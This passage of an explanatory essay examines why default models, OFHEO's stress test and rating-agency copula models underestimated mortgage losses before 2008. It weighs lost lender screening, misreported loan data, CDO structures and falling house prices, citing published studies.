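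| Expected loss, % of original balance | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Refitted, with extra variables | 0.3 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

A negative number means that fees exceed losses. These estimates also rose very late. For loans made in 2005, the fullest model, run under the same scenario each time, gave an expected loss of 0.1 percent at the end of that year and 3.0 percent in the third quarter of 2008. Each test applied the same percentage changes to current house prices. While prices were high, the scenario left most borrowers with plenty of equity. After prices fell, it pushed many more of them underwater, so the capital requirement would have jumped just when capital was hardest to raise.

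The 1992 law barred OFHEO from including new business in the stress test for the first four years after it issued the rule, until September 2005. GAO recommended leaving it out after that as well, mainly because OFHEO would have to guess what the companies' managers would do in a crisis, and those guesses could dominate the result. Fannie Mae officials expected new business to lower the capital requirement, because good borrowers who refinanced would come back into the portfolio. But in the early 1990s the Department of Housing and Urban Development had run its own stress test with new business and found that it raised the requirement. The department had assumed that managers would struggle to tell when a downturn was starting and that the companies would have to keep buying mortgages through it, which was much closer to what happened in 2006 and 2007.

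A simpler option was already in use in the stress test for Farmer Mac, a small government-sponsored company that buys farm mortgages. That test replaced loans as borrowers paid them off. A similar rule for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have included some loans made when house prices were high, although OFHEO would still have had to decide how risky to assume those loans were. GAO preferred to leave new lending to the judgment of OFHEO's examiners.

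### Why OFHEO never refitted the model

The 1992 law required OFHEO to set the test by regulation after public comment, make it specific enough for others to apply, and make the model public. OFHEO published every equation and weight and promised the companies the computer code. Its acting director, Mark Kinsey, told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box". Publication let the companies plan their capital and let investors check the method, but it also meant that changing a weight required a new round of rulemaking. Frame and colleagues think this discouraged OFHEO from updating the model.

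OFHEO had expected to update the stress test. While the agency was writing the rule, Fannie Mae and some others asked it to severely limit future changes. OFHEO declined, and wrote that new data would "doubtlessly" suggest refitting the models from time to time. But it set no schedule, and the models' weights stayed the same until Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed.

The publication duty can't be the whole explanation, because OFHEO did change other parts of the rule. It proposed its first amendments on December 18, 2001, three months after publishing the rule (Federal Register, 2001), and made amendments final the following March (OFHEO, 2002). They dealt with apartment-building loans, the companies' own borrowing, and the risk that insurers and other trading partners would fail to pay. A later proposal, OFHEO's *Risk-based capital*, describes its technical amendments as "capital neutral"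 and postpones changes to the equations for the cost of a default.

An update that raised the capital requirement would have met more resistance. OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year, and the two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounting, its initial budget authorization for 2005 required the agency to replace its director before it could receive the money. I find this political pressure a more convincing reason for the delay than the paperwork, but the paperwork added to it, because public rulemaking gave the companies notice of every proposed change and a chance to fight it.

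Publishing the model also let the companies work out which risks required no extra capital. Because the model ignored credit scores, a loan to a borrower with a score of 620 required no more capital than a loan to an otherwise identical borrower with a score of 780. Frame and colleagues argue that this let the companies take on borrowers with weak credit histories, although the small decline in scores suggests that they did not do so on a large scale.

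People who commented on the draft rule had foreseen a similar problem with interest rates, warning that a company could buy cheap financial contracts that paid off only in the test's two scenarios. OFHEO replied that the companies could also hedge against any scenarios it added to the rule. It planned instead to run extra scenarios outside the rule, and noted that it had the power to act if they revealed a weakness. It also said that running the model on its own systems would let it try out improvements. It could therefore have checked the companies against refitted weights, or a steeper fall in house prices, without first changing the published test.

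## What went wrong in the models behind mortgage security ratings?

OFHEO's stress test had to show whether two companies would survive a bad decade. A rating agency had to grade each slice of a mortgage pool separately, so it had to estimate the probability that defaults would exceed each of several thresholds. The average default rate isn't enough to determine those probabilities. Suppose two pools each have an average default rate of 5 percent. In the first, the rate stays close to 5 percent whatever happens to the economy. In the second, it is near zero in most years and 25 percent in a bad one. A slice that loses money only when 20 percent of the loans default is safe in the first pool and risky in the second.

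### Cutting a pool into tranches

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain tranches with two bonds, each of which has a 10 percent chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1. An arranger pools the bonds and sells two claims of $1 each. The junior claim pays only if neither bond defaults, and the senior claim pays unless both do. If the defaults are independent, the junior claim fails 19 percent of the time and the senior claim 1 percent. The senior claim is then much safer than either bond, although the pool's total risk hasn't changed. If the two bonds always default together, the senior claim fails 10 percent of the time, so it is no safer than either bond.

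A mortgage pool works the same way, with thousands of loans and more tranches. A tranche's credit enhancement is the share of losses that other parts of the deal absorb before that tranche loses anything. In subprime deals, this cushion changed over time. Gorton points out that it depended on how fast borrowers paid off their loans and how much interest was left over after paying investors, which made it sensitive to house prices.

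Agencies based their grades on either the probability of default or the expected loss. In Fitch's historical data, 0.19 percent of corporate bonds rated AAA defaulted within ten years, while 3.74 percent of those rated BBB did. The ten investment grades, from AAA down to BBB−, cover annual default rates of only 0.02 to 0.75 percent, so a small error in the estimated default rate could move a bond by several grades. Less than 1 percent of corporate issues were rated AAA, compared with about 60 percent of structured products worldwide.

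The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Key Excerpts from FCIC Staff Interview of Roger Stein* describes how Moody's assessed subprime pools. From 2005, Stein led the Moody's group that developed the agency's new subprime model. The model generated 1,250 economic scenarios and predicted the pool's losses in each. Moody's then multiplied the worst loss by a factor greater than two. With a worst loss of 10 percent and a factor of 2.2, for example, the top tranche would need a cushion of 22 percent. Analysts could adjust that number, and they separately checked how the deal would distribute its cash.

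### How correlation changes the risk

Suppose a tranche loses money once more than 10 percent of the loans in its pool default. If the pool holds 100 loans that default independently, each with a probability of 5 percent, the chance of a loss is about 1 percent. If the true probability is 10 percent, the chance is about 42 percent. A default model that predicted 5 percent would then be 50 percent too low, slightly less than the error Kiefer and Mayock found when they applied a model of 2006 refinancings to those of 2007.

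Mortgages don't default independently, because a recession or a fall in house prices affects many borrowers at once. The one-factor Gaussian copula is a simple way to represent this. It gives each borrower i a score for financial health:

Zᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1−ρ) × εᵢ

M is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and εᵢ is the borrower's own luck. They are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. ρ, which is between 0 and 1, is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores. A borrower defaults if their score Zᵢ falls below Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. This cutoff gives every borrower a default probability of p, whatever the value of ρ.

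Once M is known, a borrower defaults with probability

P(default | M) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × M) / √(1−ρ))

In a very large pool, individual luck averages out, so this is also the share of loans that default. The share exceeds x when M is low enough. Solving for that value of M gives the large-pool formula:

P(share > x) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1−ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x)) / √ρ)

For p = 5 percent and x = 10 percent, Φ⁻¹(p) is −1.645 and Φ⁻¹(x) is −1.282. With ρ at 0.05, the expression inside the outer brackets is −1.77, and the chance of a loss is about 4 percent. With ρ at 0.20, the expression is −1.11, and the chance is about 13 percent. The average default rate is 5 percent in both cases, so a model could predict that average exactly and still give the wrong risk for the tranche.

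The next table adds a safer tranche, which loses money only if more than 20 percent of the loans default:

| Default probability and correlation | Chance that over 10% default | Chance that over 20% default |
|---|---|---|
| p = 5%, ρ = 0.05 | 3.8% | 0.01% |
| p = 5%, ρ = 0.20 | 13.2% | 2.3% |
| p = 10%, ρ = 0.05 | 44.2% | 2.0% |
| p = 10%, ρ = 0.20 | 38.1% | 11.9% |

For the safer tranche, either raising the correlation to 0.20 or doubling the default probability makes a loss roughly 200 times as likely, and the two errors together make it about 1,000 times as likely. For the riskier tranche, default probability matters much more than correlation. Once the average default rate has reached the tranche's threshold, a higher correlation slightly lowers the chance of a loss because it concentrates the defaults in fewer, worse outcomes.

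### CDOs multiplied the errors

The lower-rated tranches of mortgage securities were hard to sell. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine*, Wall Street solved this by creating collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) to buy them. These CDOs pooled tranches, mostly rated BBB or A, from many mortgage deals and issued new tranches against them. Most of the new tranches were rated AAA. The securities firms argued, and the agencies accepted, that if one BBB tranche failed, a second was very unlikely to fail at the same time. Coval and colleagues report that the share of CDOs backed by other structured securities rose from 2.6 percent in 1998 to 55 percent in 2006.

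Coval and colleagues simulated how errors grow in such a structure. They began with 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years, and a bond that defaulted lost half its value. In each pool, a junior tranche took the first 6 percent of losses, a middle tranche took the next 6 percent, and a senior tranche took the rest. The researchers then combined the 40 middle tranches, which had the lowest investment-grade rating, into a second pool and divided it in the same proportions. Under these assumptions, 94 percent of the resulting CDO deserved an AAA rating.

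The next table shows the ratings the tranches would deserve if the bonds' default probability were higher than assumed, leaving out pluses and minuses:

| Tranche | 5%, as assumed | 7.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, original pool | BBB | B | CCC | CC |
| Senior, original pool | AAA | AAA | A | BBB |
| Middle, CDO | AAA | BBB | Below the scale | Below the scale |
| Senior, CDO | AAA | AAA | AAA | B |

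Doubling the default probability lowers the expected payment on an original senior tranche by only 0.01 percent, but the tranche loses its AAA rating. The same error halves the expected payment on the CDO's middle tranche, which had also been rated AAA. The CDO's senior tranche withstands an increase in the default probability to 10 percent, but at 12.5 percent it drops from AAA to B.

Errors in correlation also compound. When Coval and colleagues raised their correlation setting from 20 to 40 percent, the CDO's middle tranche fell from AAA to B. At 60 percent, it lost a quarter of its expected payment. These settings seem to be on a different scale from the ρ values in the table above. The copula reproduces the default rates they published for the original tranches when ρ is 0.04, the square of 0.20, so their change from 20 to 40 percent probably corresponds to raising ρ from 0.04 to 0.16.

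The simulation also understates the risk of CDOs because it assumes that defaults in different pools are unrelated. A nationwide fall in house prices would hit all the pools at once. Suppose a CDO holds 40 copies of the first tranche in the worked example, each from a different large pool with p = 5 percent and ρ = 0.05, and that a tranche pays nothing if its threshold is passed. Each tranche has about a 4 percent chance of failing. The chance that more than ten fail is less than one in a million if the pools are independent, but about 4 percent if the same M drives every pool, because all 40 then fail together and pooling them provides no diversification.

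The agencies' standard CDO software, including Fitch's VECTOR, Moody's CDOROM and S&P's CDO Evaluator, used versions of the copula. The formula could represent pools that fail together, but the agencies wrongly assumed that they mostly wouldn't.

### What the agencies put into their models

Stein told the commission that losses estimated from historical data were too low, both on average and in the worst scenarios. So his group adjusted the model until its losses matched the views of Moody's mortgage analysts. The group assumed that fewer borrowers would avoid default by paying off their loans early, reduced the benefit of rising house prices, and treated loans with weak documentation as riskier than they had been in the data. The factor that multiplied the worst scenario was also based on expert judgment.

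He said a modeler could rely on history alone only if the data were plentiful and covered several economic cycles, the model was complete, and the world wouldn't change. He believed none of these conditions held, so he overrode the data. In his view, past loans were a good guide to the shapes of the relationships but gave levels that were too optimistic. This is close to the distinction between discrimination and calibration. The model could rank pools consistently, but the level of losses it predicted depended on what the analysts believed.

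Stein was defending his own work after the crash, but his account suggests that Moody's did not blindly trust its equations. The company had seen that its data were too optimistic and had corrected for that, though not by enough. He also said that in later experiments, even adding data from the crisis did not produce large enough extreme losses without further judgment. In its conclusions, the commission blamed the crisis on people's decisions, not on "computer models gone haywire."

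The US Senate's 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, found that Moody's and S&P had inadequate data on how newer, riskier loans would perform. These included interest-only loans and "option" loans, which let borrowers pay less than the interest due. It found that between 2004 and 2007 both agencies knew about growing mortgage fraud, lax lending and unsustainable house prices, but did not adequately build these risks into their models. The report also blames commercial pressure and the agencies' failure to apply revised models to securities they had already rated.

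The models depended heavily on house prices continuing to rise. In a June 2007 speech, the American fund manager Robert Rodriguez described a conference call with Fitch that March. He said Fitch described a model that assumed prices would grow by a low or middle single-digit percentage each year. The model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time, and would fail completely if they fell by 1 or 2 percent a year. This is one investor's account, but a model that needed rising prices would have been of little use after 2006, when prices fell.

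S&P changed its main mortgage model in November 2007, more than a year after national house prices peaked on the Case-Shiller index. Rajan and colleagues note that the revision raised predicted defaults on loans with no documentation by about 60 percent. If the new predictions were right, the old ones had been about 38 percent too low. The revision fits Rajan and colleagues' argument that lenders had stopped collecting soft information.

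### Why calm years hid the common risk

A lender with a million loans has a lot of data on how borrowers differ, but very little on ρ. All the borrowers in a given year face the same economy, so each year provides only one observation of M, however many loans there are. Several years of rising house prices may add little more, because conditions in one year resemble those in the next.

High correlation can also make a pool look safer than it is. With p at 5 percent and ρ at 0.20, the large-pool formula gives a default rate below 5 percent about two-thirds of the time, with a median of 3.3 percent. A few very bad outcomes raise the average to 5 percent. Someone who sees only ordinary years will therefore tend to underestimate both the average default rate and the correlation.

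Kojucharov, Martin and colleagues (2008), in *The Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, built this problem into a model of the market. In their model, investors know how risky a new borrower is, but not how much weight to give to shocks that hit everyone. They estimate that weight from the default and early-payoff rates they observe. Between 2002 and 2005, defaults were low and stable, so the investors concluded that such shocks mattered little. More of them bought subprime securities, the extra interest they demanded for the risk fell, and lending standards loosened. When defaults surged in 2006, the investors abandoned that belief and the market collapsed.

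The researchers found that the 2006 default rate would have been almost impossible under the 2003 settings unless common shocks had a large weight. But they could also reproduce the later defaults by gradually making the common shocks larger and worse on average. Under the first explanation, the risk had been there all along but didn't show in data from calm years, while under the second, the economy itself had changed. It is hard to tell which is right from a few years of default rates, and an investor who wanted to be safe would have needed to allow for both.

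The simulation shows that investors could have reached the wrong conclusion by learning sensibly from the data, but it can't show that actual investors reasoned this way. They also had reasons to expect common shocks that did not appear in recent default rates. One was the regional housing bust that OFHEO had used for its stress test.

### Which ratings failed

Losses differed widely between mortgage securities and the CDOs built from them. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018), by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig, tracks private mortgage securities issued up to 2008. By the end of 2013, those originally rated AAA had lost 2.3 percent on average, and the subprime securities among them had done particularly well. The table compares this result with Coval and colleagues' figures for lower-rated securities and CDOs. The middle column gives Fitch's historical ten-year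 default rate for corporate bonds with the same rating.

| Securities | Default rate implied by the rating | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AAA mortgage securities | 0.19% | Average losses of 2.3% by the end of 2013 |
| 20 BBB subprime securities in the ABX 07-01 index | 3.74% | Market price of about 5 cents on the dollar by August 2008 |
| 30 AAA tranches of CDOs underwritten by Merrill Lynch in 2007 | 0.19% | 27 downgraded to junk by 2008 |

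Market prices, downgrades and realized losses measure different things, so the outcomes are not directly comparable. Prices of the safest securities fell much further than their eventual losses could justify. According to Rajan and colleagues, an index based on AAA subprime tranches dropped by about 45 percent in the eight months from July 2007. An investor who had to sell then could lose a large amount on a security that later repaid almost in full.

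An average loss of 2.3 percent was still high for an AAA rating. A default rate of 0.19 percent would produce an average loss of only 0.19 percent even if every default wiped out the whole investment. But a rating is supposed to average over good and bad decades, and these securities went through a very bad one. If a crash this large happened in at most one decade in twelve, and losses were zero in the others, the average loss would be consistent with the rating. Ospina and Uhlig judge that the AAA securities were only modestly misrated.

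Their result fits the simulation, where senior tranches of the original pools lost very little even when the default probability doubled, because the lower tranches absorbed losses first. CDOs had bought those lower tranches and turned most of them into new AAA securities, so the same defaults that left the original senior tranches mostly intact could destroy CDO securities with the same rating.

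Even an accurate rating would not have shown when losses were likely to come. Coval and colleagues compare a senior tranche to insurance against a collapse of the whole economy, because a large pool averages out individual defaults but leaves the shared risk. A corporate bond with the same rating may default because of one company's mistakes while the investor's other holdings are doing well, but a senior CDO tranche was most likely to default when those holdings were losing value too. The commission found that the largest losses fell on firms such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, UBS and the insurer AIG, which had kept or guaranteed the CDO tranches they considered safest.

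## What had changed: the borrowers, the lenders or house prices?

The models of individual loans, OFHEO's stress test and the rating agencies' models all predicted too few defaults. Lenders had moved into riskier loans, mainly by accepting smaller down payments, but Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues show in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* that this change was too small to explain the rise in defaults. Among securitized subprime loans, the average loan made in 2006 defaulted more often than the riskiest category of loans made in 2004. Even if lenders had made only that riskiest kind of loan in 2006, there would have been fewer defaults if those loans had performed like the ones made in 2004.

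A change in the mix of loans, P(x), therefore can't fully explain the rise in defaults. Borrowers with the same recorded traits must also have become more likely to default. Some economists think lenders stopped checking things the records don't show. Others found that the records were often false, and still others mainly blame falling house prices. These causes look the same in a default model, but they call for different remedies.

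### Lenders who stopped asking

A loan officer who interviews an applicant may learn that the applicant's job is at risk, or that an appraiser has overstated the value of the house. Collecting this soft information takes time, but a lender that keeps its loans has a reason to do it. Investors who buy a loan can check the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio, but not what the loan officer learned, so they pay the same price whether or not the lender collected soft information.

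Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and down payment, but 80 of them would default at a rate of 5 percent and the other 20 at a rate of 40 percent. A lender that keeps its loans interviews everyone and turns away the 20, so a model fitted to its records predicts a default rate of 5 percent. If the lender can sell every loan, it may stop interviewing and lend to all 100, of whom 12 percent will default. The model's prediction is then 58 percent below the actual rate, although neither the applicants nor the economy has changed.

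Rajan and colleagues describe this as a case of the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical relationship estimated under one set of policies can break down under another, because people change their behavior in response. The link between credit scores and defaults depended on how lenders chose among applicants, and that choice changed once lenders could sell the loans. Default models had helped make those sales possible, since investors needed a standard way to value loans before they would buy them in bulk.

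Researchers can't observe soft information either, so Rajan and colleagues looked for signs of it in interest rates. If loan officers act on what they learn, two borrowers with the same score and down payment will often pay different rates. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3 percent of the variation in rates on securitized subprime loans in 1997 and 50 percent by 2006. Soft information should matter most for borrowers with low scores, so its loss should be clearest among them. At any given credit score below 600, the standard deviation of interest rates fell by about 0.15 percentage points a year, compared with about 0.05 points at higher scores.

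Interest rates may have changed for other reasons. Credit scores may have become more accurate as the industry gathered more data on subprime borrowers, which would have given lenders good reason to rely on them. But more accurate scores should not have made the default model's predictions worse.

The researchers fitted a logit model to about 268,000 loans made from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitized about 35 percent of subprime loans on average. They kept the weights fixed and predicted two-year defaults on later loans, when the securitized share averaged about 70 percent. The second column below shows how much of the variation in interest rates the score and loan-to-value ratio explained each year, and the last column gives the published errors converted to EvA.

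| Year of loan | Variation in interest rates explained | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | EvA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 20% | 12.0% | 16.0% | −25 |
| 2002 | 18% | 9.4% | 14.1% | −33 |
| 2003 | 32% | 6.9% | 11.9% | −42 |
| 2004 | 40% | 6.1% | 13.9% | −56 |
| 2005 | 48% | 6.4% | 21.1% | −70 |
| 2006 | 50% | 7.7% | 33.2% | −77 |

The model rated the 2006 loans much safer than the 2001 loans, but the 2006 loans defaulted twice as often. One likely reason for the safer rating is that the average credit score had risen from 611 to 636, so by that measure the borrowers had improved.

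The errors for 2001 to 2004 are hard to blame on house prices, because the national Case-Shiller index stayed above its level of two years earlier until August 2007. Unemployment after the 2001 recession may explain some of the early errors, since the model has no input for it. But the error had grown to −56 percent for loans made in 2004, and unemployment fell over the next two years.

### Which loans the model got wrong

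If the loss of soft information caused the errors, the errors should be largest where soft information matters most. They were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments. For 2006 loans, a credit score 70 points lower was associated with an error about a third larger.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a shock that raised every borrower's z by the same amount would also raise risky borrowers' default rates by more percentage points than safe borrowers' rates.

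Comparing loans by documentation gives a better test, because a lender has less left to find out by asking when a borrower has documented a job, income and assets. The researchers fitted separate models for low-documentation and full-documentation loans, and refitted them each year on all earlier loans. For 2002 loans, both models predicted default rates about 2.8 percentage points too low. For 2006 loans, the error was 20.1 points for low-documentation loans and 9.8 points for full-documentation loans.

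Low-documentation borrowers had higher credit scores and lower loan-to-value ratios on average, so a shock that hit all borrowers equally would not obviously have produced larger errors for them. Local house prices are also unlikely to explain the gap, because the two kinds of loan were common in mostly the same zip codes. Low-documentation borrowers could still have been more sensitive to a downturn, for example if more of them were self-employed or were speculating on house prices.

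The researchers also ran a placebo test, checking for the effect in a period when the supposed cause was absent. They fitted a model to low-documentation loans from 1997 and 1998 and predicted defaults on those made in 1999, then added the 1999 loans and predicted defaults for 2000. Securitization was still fairly low in all of these years. The model underpredicted the default rate by about 1 percentage point each time, against actual rates of 11 to 12 percent, and neither error was statistically distinguishable from zero. The method therefore worked when little had changed. But the placebo years differed from 2005 and 2006 in more than securitization, so the test can't show that securitization caused the model's later failure.

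Finally, they gave the refitted models the actual change in state house prices over the two years after each loan. The error fell from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans, so roughly half of it remained. That remainder is only an upper limit on the effect of lost soft information because, as Kiefer and Mayock found, a model can be given the actual fall in prices and still underestimate how strongly borrowers respond.

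If Rajan and colleagues are right, a longer loan history could make a model worse, because it would include more loans from the years when lenders screened carefully. A better remedy would be to give lenders a reason to keep screening. Congress tried this in 2010 by requiring firms that securitize mortgages to keep a 5 percent stake in them.

### The jump at a credit score of 620

The evidence so far compares different years, and many things changed between them. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007) instead compares borrowers who applied in the same years and had almost the same credit score. In the 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had warned lenders about borrowers with scores below 620. Keys and his coauthors argue that private investors adopted 620 as a rule of thumb, so lenders could sell a loan more easily if the borrower scored 621 rather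 than 619.

Their data cover more than a million securitized home-purchase loans made from 2001 to 2006. Among low-documentation loans, there were more than twice as many just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The borrowers just above should have been very slightly safer, but they defaulted more often. The difference was 10 to 25 percent of the average default rate, which was 5 percent. The researchers concluded that lenders had screened these borrowers less carefully because their loans were easier to sell. For full-documentation loans, the number of loans also doubled at the corresponding threshold of 600, but default rates did not differ. This fits the idea that soft information matters less when the borrower has documented everything.

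Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, dispute this explanation. The original data contained only securitized loans, so nobody could use them to check whether lenders sold a larger share of loans above a credit score of 620. Bubb and Kaufman used data that also included loans the lenders kept. The number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the share that lenders sold did not. They think lenders were following Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's instructions to examine applicants below 620 more closely, and would have done so whether or not they planned to sell the loan.

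The original researchers replied that this analysis mixed the market for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with the separate market for loans sold to private investors. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18 percent of the relevant loans had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also found a jump in defaults, with no jump in sales, among loans too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) then studied both securitized and bank-held loans and again found that securitization affected screening of low-documentation subprime borrowers.

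The two sides also interpret the effects of two state laws differently. New Jersey and Georgia passed laws against predatory lending in 2002 and 2003 and soon repealed or relaxed them. Keys and colleagues found that the jump in the number of loans at a credit score of 620 shrank while the laws were strictly enforced and quickly returned afterward. They treat the laws as a temporary obstacle to securitization. But the laws also restricted risky lending directly, and Bubb and Kaufman found the laws had no effect on the share of loans lenders sold.

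Bubb and Kaufman's objection is serious, because without a jump in sales at 620 the threshold can't be used to measure the effect of selling loans. But both sides agree that lenders screened less carefully above 620 and that more of those borrowers defaulted. This supports half of the soft-information argument, that what a lender learns beyond the standard inputs affects defaults. The effect was only 0.5 to 1 percentage point, far smaller than the errors for 2005 and 2006. However, it is the difference between more and less careful screening at one score, and lenders who stopped screening altogether could have raised defaults by more.

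### False entries in the loan files

A model can also fail because its inputs are wrong. One common problem was the hidden second lien, a second loan against the same house that the seller of the first loan did not report. Suppose a buyer pays $200,000 for a house with a first loan of $160,000 and a second of $40,000. If the record omits the second loan, the loan-to-value ratio appears to be 80 percent and the borrower appears to have $40,000 of equity. In fact the borrower has none, and any fall in the price of the house leaves them owing more than it is worth.

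Some loans also involved false occupancy claims. Borrowers who bought a house as an investment often said they would live in it, which got them a lower interest rate. They had less to lose by defaulting, because they would not lose their home.

Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2013), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, measured false occupancy reports and hidden second liens by comparing what sellers told investors about each loan with the borrower's credit-bureau file from the same time. More than 6 percent of the loans reported as owner-occupied went to borrowers who lived elsewhere. More than 7 percent of the loans reported as having no second lien had one, or 13.6 percent on a broader definition. About one loan in ten had at least one of these problems. Loans with false occupancy defaulted over 60 percent more often than similar loans with accurate records, and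 those with hidden second liens about 70 percent more often.

Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, found signs of misreporting in about 48 percent of the loans they studied. They looked for overstated appraisals, unreported second mortgages and false claims of owner occupancy, which they detected by checking where the property tax bill was sent. Loans with at least one of these signs were 51 percent more likely to become delinquent. Misreporting was about as common in full-documentation loans as in low-documentation ones, so full documentation did not guarantee accurate information.

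Borrowers were not the only ones responsible. In two-thirds of the hidden second liens that Griffin and Maturana found, the same lender had issued both loans. Piskorski and colleagues found that one large subprime lender's internal records listed almost all of the second liens that investors had not been told about. False occupancy claims seem to have entered that lender's records earlier, through the borrower or a broker.

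Overstated income is harder to measure, because credit files don't contain a borrower's income. *Owner-Occupancy Fraud and Mortgage Performance* (Elul, Payne and Tilson, 2023) cites work by Atif Mian and Amir Sufi that links overstated income to unusually fast growth in mortgage lending, but the paper gives no rate of income misreporting comparable to those for occupancy and second liens.

These false entries can explain only part of the models' errors. In Piskorski and colleagues' sample, misreported loans made up about 10 percent of all loans and just over 15 percent of defaults. If the misreported loans had defaulted at the same rate as the others, total defaults would have been about 6 percent lower. The same calculation with Griffin and Maturana's figures gives about 20 percent fewer delinquencies, assuming that misreporting accounts for the whole difference in risk. But in Rajan and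 colleagues' sample, the default rate was more than twice as high for 2006 loans as for 2004 loans.

Even these numbers overstate the effect on a model. If false entries were equally common in the data used to fit the model, its weights would already account for them, and only an increase in misreporting would add to the error. Misreporting did increase during the boom. Elul and colleagues estimate that the share of home-purchase borrowers who misreported occupancy peaked at 6.8 percent in early 2006 and stayed between 2 and 3 percent after the boom.

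Misreporting also occurred in loans that lenders did not sell to private investors. Privately sold loans made up fewer than half of the false-occupancy loans that Elul and colleagues found for 2005 to 2007, and the rest included loans that banks kept and loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac guaranteed. Yavas and Zhu (2024), in *Misreporting of second liens in portfolio mortgages and privately securitized mortgages*, found that lenders failed to report more than 40 percent of the second liens on loans they kept. Making lenders keep more of the risk might therefore do little to improve the data. Auditing a sample of loans against outside records is a more direct remedy.

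### What forecasters could have known about house prices

Gerardi and colleagues think the main mistake was about house prices. They divide the growth in foreclosures into two parts:

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

Here f is foreclosures, p is house prices and t is time. The first term on the right is how strongly foreclosures respond to prices, and the second is how fast prices change. A forecaster could have been wrong about either. Data from a boom might have contained too little information about how borrowers behave when prices fall, or the forecaster might have understood that behavior well enough but not expected prices to fall.

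To find out which, the researchers fitted default models using only data through 2004, then gave them the actual path of house prices. The models predicted a large increase in foreclosures starting in 2007. This is surprising because hardly any of the subprime loans in the data had gone through a fall in prices. But when the researchers used the industry's standard data, which follow individual loans, the predicted increase was smaller than the real one.

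Loan-level data can hide risk when borrowers refinance. If a homeowner refinances twice and then defaults on the third loan, loan records show two successes and one default, although the household's time in the house ended in foreclosure. The researchers had a second dataset, covering Massachusetts homebuyers since the late 1980s, that followed each household until it sold or lost the house. It also included years of falling prices and gave a more accurate estimate of how foreclosures respond to prices. As far as they could tell, few in the industry used it.

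Some analysts were about right on how much subprime loans would lose if house prices fell. In August 2005, a large investment bank published an analysis of a typical deal backed by 2005 subprime loans. In its "meltdown" scenario, house prices fell 5 percent over the life of the deal and the loans lost 17 percent of their value. By the time of Gerardi and colleagues' study, market prices implied a loss of 18.3 percent. But the bank had given the meltdown a probability of only 5 percent. It gave 50 percent to a scenario in which house prices rose 5 percent and 15 percent to one in which they rose 11 percent.

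The match between 17 and 18.3 percent is partly luck, because the second figure reflects market prices during a panic and national house prices fell by much more than 5 percent. Still, the report shows that at least some professionals knew how bad a fall would be. Their error was in the probability they gave to the fall, so a better default model would not have helped them much.

Gerardi and colleagues also reject a popular explanation that subprime borrowers defaulted because their monthly payments jumped when low introductory rates expired. Most borrowers who defaulted on adjustable-rate subprime loans did so long before their rate first changed.

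### How much of the increase came from prices

The effects of house prices and lending standards are hard to separate, because loose lending can push prices up and later defaults can push them down. If a city had both reckless lenders and a price crash, a simple comparison would attribute defaults to the crash that the lenders had caused.

Palmer (2023), in *An IV Hazard Model of Loan Default*, deals with this by using the fact that cities with big swings in house prices in the 1980s tended to have big swings in the 2000s as well. Subprime lending was not yet widespread in the 1980s, so those earlier swings can't have been a response to it. Palmer first predicts each city's price changes from its history and other observed factors, leaving a remainder, v, that may reflect local lending. The default model then includes v as an extra input:

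default rate at loan age t = λ₀(t) × exp(βX + γv)

λ₀(t) is the usual default rate at that age, and X contains the price change and the borrower's and loan's traits. Because γv absorbs the part of price changes that may be mixed up with lending, the weight on prices in β should measure the effect of prices alone. This works only if a city's price swings in the 1980s have no other connection to defaults twenty years later. Palmer checked that they don't predict where subprime lending grew fastest, and got similar results with other ways of isolating price changes.

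The July 2025 revision of the paper attributes about 60 percent of the differences in default rates between the 2003 and 2007 subprime vintages to falling house prices. It attributes another 30 percent to changes in the types of loans and any unrecorded changes in borrowers that accompanied them. If the 2003 borrowers had faced the same prices as the 2006 borrowers, the model predicts that 17 percent of them would have defaulted each year instead of 8 percent.

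These results leave a large role for lending, and its actual role may be larger. Comparing cities can show how borrowers respond when prices fall, but not why prices fell nationwide. If easy credit inflated the national boom, lending would also account for some of the 60 percent.

### Defaults among borrowers with good credit

If house prices were the main cause, defaults should also have risen among borrowers considered safe. The economists Manuel Adelino, Antoinette Schoar and Felipe Severino argued in 2016 that this had happened. They found that mortgage lending had grown at all levels of income and credit score, and that middle-income, high-income and prime borrowers accounted for a much larger share of delinquencies during the crisis than before. In their view, lenders and homebuyers of all kinds had expected prices to keep rising.

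Frame and colleagues found that defaults also rose several-fold on the loans of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, although the borrowers' recorded characteristics had changed little. Private securitization can't directly explain these defaults, but it may have contributed to them by inflating house prices.

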